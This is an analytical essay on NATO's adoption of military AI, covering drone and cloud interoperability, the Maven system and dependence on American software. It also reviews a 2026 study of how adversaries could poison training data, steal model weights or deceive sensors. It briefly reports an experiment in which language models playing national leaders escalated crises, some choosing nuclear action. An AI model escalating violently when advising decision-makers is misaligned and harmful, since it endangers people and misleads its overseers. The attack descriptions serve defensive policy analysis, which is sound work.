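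The plan recognises that allies have to manage different levels of autonomy within one force. Shared data formats cannot solve this problem. For example, a Dutch and a Polish drone might exchange positions perfectly, but if only one needs an operator's approval before following a vehicle, the same order would produce different results. Allies therefore need to agree on what a machine may do after an order, as well as on how to write the message. The public text contains no deadlines or quantities, so it is closer to a list of aims than to a plan.

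Franklin Kramer, a former US assistant secretary of defense, made more specific proposals in *NATO deterrence and defense*, the Initiative's advice for the July 2023 Vilnius summit. He wanted NATO's planners to require low-cost uncrewed aircraft and boats, some with AI. He also wanted a US-led consortium to build them with commercial companies. By comparison, an American Reaper drone cost $28 million and a Global Hawk $141 million. Kramer proposed a "targeting mesh", in which many cheap drones share their sensor data over short-range radio and guide a missile to its target.

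Kramer's evidence was encouraging but came from easier conditions than NATO would face against Russia. A US naval task force in the Gulf had deployed about two dozen sea drones linked by AI and exercised with six countries, including Bahrain and Israel. This showed that navies could share commercial equipment without the usual trouble over classified systems, but it did not show that the equipment would survive Russian jamming. The idea for the mesh came from a RAND study of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Kramer called the approach "equally applicable" to a Russian attack on NATO, but a ship in a strait is much easier to find than an armoured vehicle in a Baltic forest.

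For command, Kramer recommended commercially based software like Ukraine's. He estimated that GIS Arta, a program that assigns targets to nearby guns, took one to two minutes from receiving information to firing. Davis had reported a fall in targeting time from twenty minutes to one. Later Initiative work credited Delta, Ukraine's digital picture of the battlefield, which Watts also admired, with a fall from seventy-two hours to about two minutes. These figures come from press reports and Ukrainian officials and start from very different baselines. They are good evidence that shared data speeds up targeting, but NATO cannot assume the same gain, because in Ukraine a single government decides who can see which data.

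### Advice before the Ankara summit

Three months before NATO's leaders met in Ankara in July 2026, the Initiative and the Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative published a brief on this difference. In *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, Zuber and Herr (2026) argued that NATO had enough sensors but was failing to combine the data they collected. They proposed a federated cloud. Allies would keep ownership of their data and decide who could see it, while shared computing services would label, combine and distribute the data they released.

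By 2029, every new cloud service would have to meet NATO standards for labelling data, moving it between classification levels and controlling access. Suppliers would have to offer open interfaces and a tested way for customers to switch to a competitor. The paper also called for NATO to finish its move to the cloud in 2029 instead of 2030, with a first working version in 2027.

France, Germany and the United States each apply a different security certificate to cloud services, which makes a shared service harder to build. Zuber and Herr's most disputable advice is that NATO should decide whether to trust a service based less on where its servers are and more on technical proof, such as who holds the encryption keys and whether auditors can verify access. Amazon Web Services, which sells to NATO, supported the brief and could lose business under rules that favour local servers. The technical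 argument is still sound, because a badly run server in Paris is no safer than a well-run one in Virginia. However, holding the encryption keys only keeps a supplier from reading a customer's data and doesn't prevent it from stopping the service on its government's orders. The brief's demand for a tested way to leave a supplier would help with that, though it conflicts with Amazon's interest in keeping customers.

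*Increasing defense spending isn't enough*, a June 2026 Atlantic Council article rather than an Initiative brief, proposes applying the same principle to weapons. New systems would have to be shown to work in a coalition before their purchase could pass the main approval stages. Allies would agree on a few "non-negotiables" for data, communications and decision support, and leave the rest to each country. Budgets would also include "interoperability debt", the later cost of connecting equipment that wasn't designed to connect.

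The advice is sensible because changes are cheapest while a system is still being designed. But it adds a test to a process that NATO wants to complete within twenty-four months. A government that needs drones urgently will be tempted to waive the test, and the article does not say when that would be acceptable.

### What NATO bought and promised

In 2025, before there was agreement on all this, NATO bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training headquarters in Norway, called it the alliance's first AI-enabled warfighting command and control system. Maven is a decision-support system that combines data and suggests options to commanders, who make the decisions. Colonel Arnel David, who runs the programme, explained the purchase by saying "We're drowning with data" in *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*,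 a report from AFCEA, a military communications association.

Maven reached full technical capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). This means that NATO's communications agency delivered what the military headquarters had asked for, but it does not show whether commanders make better decisions with Maven. NATO's security board separately cleared the system for the classified network. Maven connects command systems across NATO's own organisation, but national armies still have their own. It can run AI models from different companies, including France's Mistral and America's Meta. In one exercise it automated the scripting and the responses of the opposing force.

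NATO also gave Google a "multi-million" dollar cloud contract in November 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). That month Tom Goffus, a senior NATO official whom Davis had interviewed three years earlier, told Defense One (2025) that another cloud, for battlefield data from Ukraine, was delayed because NATO had the equipment but no policy for certifying the system as safe to use. This supports Davis's view that procedure holds NATO back at least as much as technology.

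The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 is the closest match to Davis's advice. In it, NATO calls for standards that machines can read and test with little human help, consistent data labels and less dependence on single vendors. The strategy is only advisory for most national purposes, but it becomes mandatory when a country joins a federated network for a NATO-led operation. Forces assigned to NATO's supreme commander in Europe must also follow the agreed standards. The rule for joining a network may come too late, because a country can discover only when it joins that its new equipment needs an expensive adapter.

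In the Ankara declaration, NATO describes only its planned warfighting cloud as "interoperable" and includes uncrewed systems separately in a list of investments. ECFR reads the declaration more broadly, as a pledge to make drones, the cloud and AI models interoperable.

A companion statement on drones gives figures for spending and training but does not set a common data format. NATO members will spend over $40 billion on counter-drone equipment in five years and train five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. They also plan an online marketplace for counter-drone systems that NATO describes as "NATO-tested, NATO-compatible". If the tests include exchanging data with other allies' equipment, the marketplace will come close to the purchase condition that the June article proposed.

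### American software and European dependence

ECFR objects that whoever controls a standard also controls how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Its main example is the Government Reference Architecture, American software meant to give drones from different makers a common foundation. The software is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages its updates and distribution. Developers at two European drone companies said they had not been shown substantial parts of the code. A European army that adopted the software could not fully check what it does or freely change it, and American export rules could restrict sales of drones built around it.

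Two companies are a small sample, and both would gain from a European alternative. The precedent ECFR cites is stronger evidence. Britain and France gave Ukraine their own cruise missiles, but Ukraine could not at first use them against targets inside Russia because the mission-planning software and data needed American approval. The United States also briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine in March 2025.

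ECFR proposes opening the source code to every participating government and having an independent multinational body handle certification and updates, much as a foundation maintains the core of the Linux operating system. If the United States refused, ECFR would have the European Union build its own architecture with Britain, Canada, Norway and Ukraine.

The case for accepting American software is that it is already available. AFCEA quotes Lubecke, an advocate of Maven, as saying that federated mission networking, NATO's own effort to connect national systems, had made slow progress for a decade, while the Maven team reached milestones in days or weeks and still worked towards NATO standards. Advocates tend to choose comparisons that favour their own programme. But ECFR concedes that the American lead is undeniable and that a parallel system would be expensive. Allies on the eastern flank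 would also have to manage without the parallel system for the years it took to build.

The objection applies to software much more than to formats. Any country can write its own adapter for a public format and keep using it without permission. But if every headquarters works through one company's platform, that company and its government have a say in how it can be used in future. Maven can run French or American models, but this reduces the dependence only a little, because the connections and working habits stay tied to Palantir even if NATO replaces the model.

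NATO can therefore reasonably use Maven now, provided it keeps its data in formats that another system can read and rehearses switching to one. For example, a headquarters could turn Maven off halfway through an exercise and try to continue the battle on another system.

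## The 2026 study of how adversaries could attack NATO's AI

A headquarters that relies on a system such as Maven also has to prepare for an enemy who tries to blind, deceive or disable it. Kunertova's report, which the Initiative published on 30 March 2026, covers how an enemy might do this and whether a fight over AI could grow into a larger war, even a nuclear one. She finds that military AI has few weaknesses that ordinary computer systems lack, and that using it does not in itself make anyone more likely to use nuclear weapons. Her evidence is better for the first finding than for the second.

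In her document survey and interviews, she looked ten years ahead. Participants in the closed workshop in Washington held two scripted discussions and considered two cases, one about autonomous weapons and one about a decision-support system. She expects AI to change warfare most in those two areas, and an enemy has less reason to attack, for example, a program that predicts when a truck needs new brakes.

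### What an attacker could aim at

Military AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power, which researchers call the AI triad. For a program that finds armoured vehicles in drone video, the data are the labelled pictures it learned from and the live video it receives. The algorithms include the learning procedure and the trained model's "weights", the numbers that store what it has learned. The computing power comes from chips, which need electricity, cooling and, if they are in a distant data centre, cables or satellites.

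An enemy who corrupts a model's training images or deceives its camera may cause it to miss a whole class of vehicle. An enemy who steals the model's weights can look for ways to manipulate it. Computing power depends on long supply chains and on buildings, power lines and cables that saboteurs can reach. A model can also fail without any attack, because the next war may be very different from the one its training data came from.

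Kunertova argues that AI does not create new kinds of weakness, because most of these dangers are familiar from hacking, espionage and sabotage. The consequences are worse, though, when commanders depend on AI to understand a situation and decide what to do. Complex systems also break down by accident, and in a crisis operators may not know whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

The experts Kunertova consulted judged people to be the most vulnerable element, ahead of data and algorithms, and computing power the least vulnerable. People fall for fraudulent messages, trust machines too much and lose skills they no longer practise. People are the weak point of most computer systems, so the result is less surprising than Kunertova suggests, and it fits her view that AI's weaknesses are mostly old ones.

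The experts also named the four most likely attacks: blinding surveillance sensors, spreading misinformation to confuse algorithms, damaging undersea cables, and spying on suppliers' laboratories. Only the spying might begin with a deceived employee, and Kunertova lists cables under computing power, supposedly the least vulnerable part. The judgements about vulnerability and likely attacks are compatible, since an enemy may choose a harder target if hitting it does more damage. But Kunertova does not define "vulnerable", so the experts may have meant that people are the easiest to attack or that people's mistakes do the most harm.

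### Seven responses to a drone attack

In the workshop's Baltic scenario, many fast, lethal, AI-enabled drones attack the region at once and overwhelm its air defences. Participants ranked seven possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. One was to use a nuclear weapon designed to produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area.

| Response | How participants judged it |
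|---|---|
| Diplomatic action | Among the first responses, often alongside electronic warfare |
| Electronic warfare, such as jamming | Among the first responses, often alongside diplomacy |
| Conventional military force | Second group |
| Cyberattack | Second group |
| Directed-energy weapons (lasers and microwaves) | Second group |
| Economic sanctions | A medium-term tool, not an immediate response |
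| Nuclear electromagnetic pulse | Least probable, most escalatory, and unacceptable over NATO territory |

These answers rank the responses by several different criteria. Participants put diplomacy and jamming first because they preferred them, set sanctions apart because they work slowly, and put the nuclear weapon last because it was dangerous. Conventional force is especially hard to rank, since it could mean shooting down a drone over Estonia or bombing the site that launched it. Kunertova doesn't give the number of participants or a tally of their answers, so readers cannot tell whether the middle group reflects broad agreement or a compromise between opposite opinions.

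Participants judged that the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties drive escalation far more than the use of AI does. By that reasoning, a missile without any AI that kills forty people in Riga would be much more escalatory than a swarm of AI-guided drones that wrecks an empty runway. Kunertova cites a 2022 war-gaming study by Erik Lin-Greenberg, who found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. This is consistent with the participants' emphasis on casualties, since shooting down a drone kills no pilot.

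The participants reasoned differently about the nuclear weapon. A nuclear burst high in the air might leave little fallout, but they judged it the most escalatory response, partly because it would break the taboo on nuclear use. They evidently thought the type of weapon can matter, but that AI does not make a weapon special in the way a nuclear warhead does.

They may well be right, but the workshop was a weak test. A better one would give one group the drone attack with AI and another group the same attack without it, then compare their responses. Kunertova describes no such comparison. Her participants also chose NATO's response, whereas the nuclear danger she set out to study is mainly that an adversary might use a pulse weapon against NATO's AI. The reluctance of experts in Washington to use one is little evidence of what Moscow would do. Citing a 2017 report to a US commission, she notes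 that many experts inside and outside Russia class a nuclear pulse attack as electronic or information warfare.

Kunertova does accept that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can cause accidental escalation. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) is gloomier, rating escalation as somewhat likely to increase in the near term because of autonomous systems in proxy wars and shorter decision times. Kunertova also worries about short decision times, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

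The advice that commanders receive might also lead to escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models, including GPT-4, played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are long out of date, and commanders make the decisions in NATO's system. Still, this risk falls under the workshop's decision-support case, for which Kunertova reports no separate results.

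### Four possible futures

Kunertova builds her scenarios from two variables: whether AI gives armed forces a real advantage, and whether adversaries feel more threatened by it.

| | Adversaries feel no more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| **AI gives a real advantage** | Guarded opportunism: most plausible | Brave new world: less likely, more dangerous |
| **AI gives no decisive advantage** | AI fatigue: least likely | Minority report: no likelihood given |

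In guarded opportunism, AI makes forces faster and lets them handle more information, but existing rules of engagement still work. Most threats stay below the threshold of war, with Russia cutting cables, breaking into data centres and spreading stories that NATO is building "killer robots". NATO responds slowly because it relies on national governments for some cyber operations. The alliance is already training for such crises. *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from the American think tank FDD, describes a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that combined cyberattacks on infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation.

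In the "brave new world" scenario, AI works equally well but Russia feels outmatched. Autonomous systems may fight "flash wars" too quickly for people to step in. Some governments resume nuclear tests, and more want pulse weapons against AI-equipped enemies. There is already some evidence for the Russian part of this scenario, since Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine includes drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify a nuclear response.

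In the "Minority report" scenario, AI brings no decisive advantage, but leaders believe it does, so they rush out autonomous prototypes before safety checks are complete and mistake routine exercises for preparations to strike. The "AI fatigue" scenario, in which AI brings neither an advantage nor a greater sense of threat, serves mainly as a baseline for comparison.

The likelihoods are Kunertova's judgements, without probabilities, and one is missing. This matters because several of her recommendations are meant to keep hype from driving strategy, and their urgency depends on how likely that is. The grid's two variables also leave out poor training and lax security, although she attributes much of the trouble in the "brave new world" scenario to them. The role of poor training is encouraging in one respect, because NATO has more control over its own training than over how threatened Russia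 feels.

### Readiness: training, backups and suppliers

Kunertova makes seven recommendations to NATO's leaders, three on readiness, three on military doctrine and one on deterrence. No one seems to have publicly replied to the study in detail. NATO does not appear to have explicitly adopted any of the recommendations, though it has since taken some steps in the same direction.

She first recommends teaching commanders, operators and policymakers what AI can and cannot do, through military education, exercises and staff training. She calls this AI literacy "an instrument of restraint", because an officer who knows that jamming is reversible is less likely to treat it as a strategic attack. The recommendation follows from the finding that people are the weakest element. However, an officer with ninety seconds to decide may be unable to use the training.

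Her second recommendation is redundancy. NATO should assume that systems will fail and rehearse other ways of passing on information. She would spread data centres over more places, limit access to a model's basic parameters to a few people, and separate training from operational use so that staff can isolate poisoned data. Shielding drones, however, makes them heavier and more expensive, and their main attraction is that they are light and cheap.

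In November, NATO (2026) released a strategy for 5G, 6G and satellite communications, the closest later step to the study, though NATO stated no link between them. NATO expects such networks to help combine counter-drone and sensor technology and to improve AI-based command. Unless units also practise working without these networks, they will give an enemy another target without adding redundancy.

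The third recommendation is a common approach to the technology industry. Kunertova proposes a trusted group of suppliers, rules for civilian engineers who work in war zones, and a code of conduct that would hold AI companies to safety and ethical standards. Companies and armed forces would also jointly practise attacks on their own systems. NATO can build on its regular contact with industry. At its annual cyber defence conference on 18 November, according to NATO (2026), allies and company leaders discussed how to keep digital services running when they are needed most.

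Agreeing on which suppliers to trust will be harder. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the models' use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the decision 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). A company that limits the military use of its models to satisfy a NATO code could therefore lose its American military business because of those limits.

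European governments have a different worry about trust. ICDS wants them to be able to use advanced military AI without the United States, and a trusted group made up mainly of American firms would not help with that. The News International's *NATO warns of security risks as AI transforms modern warfare* (2026) reported that the alliance's dependence on private companies was again a central concern at NATO Edge, a conference in Izmir in November. Its main example was Ukraine's reliance on SpaceX satellites for battlefield communications. The code would also have to fit European Union requirements. The GLOBSEC US Foundation recommends "responsibility by design" as a common baseline for NATO and the EU, which could spare companies from satisfying two unrelated sets of rules.

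### Doctrine: who may act, and how fast

Kunertova's three recommendations on doctrine concern how commanders use the equipment. She wants them to judge AI by its military effect, such as how well it matches interceptors to incoming drones, instead of by statistical scores. She also wants exercises to include damaged sensors and misleading data, so that troops learn to question AI without slowing down too much. Military effect is the right final measure, but testers usually need scores as well, because they have to judge a system before anyone uses it in battle.

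She also wants planners to consider the electromagnetic spectrum, which carries radio, radar and satellite signals, from the start of an operation. They would assign frequencies in advance and store shielded generators and radios near the front. If an attack knocked out ground stations, drones or balloons could relay messages. NATO's standard for survivability would cover data centres and commercial satellites as well as traditional command posts.

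The most contentious recommendation is to clarify escalation thresholds. Allies would agree which AI-enabled attacks, and which attacks on NATO's own AI, are serious enough to trigger a response. They would also authorise commanders in advance to act in some emergencies without first asking their governments. How seriously to treat an attack on AI infrastructure depends on how essential the AI is to an armed force, as *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also suggests. For example, a raid on a data centre could cost lives if the centre runs air defence, but would be a nuisance if it handles payroll.

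Advance authority would let officers respond to drones that can arrive before thirty-two governments have finished a meeting, and an enemy who expects a prompt response may be less tempted to attack. But a delay gives people time to discover that a radar picture is false. Kunertova warns that officers under time pressure may rely on compromised AI, and an officer with advance authority could then retaliate for an attack that never happened.

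Advance authority could therefore reduce escalation or speed it up, depending on what it covers, which she does not specify. Permission to jam or shoot down drones over allied territory is fairly safe, as long as crews can tell them from passenger aircraft. Permission to strike launch sites in another country is much more dangerous, and governments should keep that decision.

Allies also have different rules on autonomous weapons. *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (Oktenli, 2026) contrasts Germany's 2021 coalition agreement, which rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control, with American policy, which permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Nobody has settled whose rule applies, or who is responsible for a mistake, when German sensors direct an American weapon.

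Oktenli proposes that each country declare its threshold in machine-readable form. The shared system would follow the strictest threshold and record which one it used, and allies would practice handling their disagreements in exercises. This protects cautious governments from taking part in strikes that their own rules forbid. But if one country insists that a person approve every shot, it could slow the whole network during a mass drone attack. A better compromise might be to apply the strictest rule to strikes abroad and let each country set the rule for defending its own territory.

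Even a compromise would need allies to agree. In the first week of December 2026 they failed to agree on how to deter Russia, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO shouldn’t wait for consensus to counter Russian attacks* (2026), though allies were moving their defences forward anyway. Groups of willing countries could also delegate authority without waiting for the rest, but an enemy might then attack where the rules slowed the response most.

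### Deterrence: keeping secrets and explaining decisions

Kunertova's final recommendation is that NATO deter attacks through ambiguity. NATO would show that its AI can survive an attack and warn that deliberate interference with decision-support systems could have serious consequences, without saying exactly how it would respond. It would also keep secret how its most sensitive systems work, which would make it harder for an enemy to judge the consequences of attacking them.

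Kunertova describes such systems as black boxes, which usually means AI whose workings even its makers cannot explain. This is hard to reconcile with the principle of explainability and traceability, under which AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". She argues, however, that ambiguity must not erode internal accountability, and NATO must still be able to tell foreign interference from a technical failure.

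Her reply resolves much of the conflict. The principle provides for checks by NATO or its members, and nobody expects NATO to explain a targeting system to Russia. A system can be secret from an enemy and still open to its owners' inspectors. A system that even its owners could not explain would fail the principle, and it would deter an enemy no better, because the enemy could not tell it from one that was only secret.

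The difficulty arises again when the allies decide who counts as an insider. Inspectors need records of how a model reaches its results, but those records would also help any spy who stole them. Kunertova wants to limit the number of people with access to model parameters, but each of the thirty-two allied governments may want to examine a system that proposes targets to its soldiers. Even some members of NATO's Review Board may lack the necessary clearance, since they need not be officials.

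Secrecy is also a political disadvantage in the scenario Kunertova thinks most plausible, in which Russia spreads stories about killer robots. NATO will find these harder to rebut if it can say little about its systems. *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support*, a commentary from CSIS, another Washington think tank, urges the alliance to be more open about what its six principles mean. NATO could publish its testing rules, and perhaps some results, without revealing how a model works. An accident would be harder to handle, because if an AI-supported strike killed civilians, the government responsible might have to choose between explaining the error in public and protecting the system. Kunertova does not say which she would put first.
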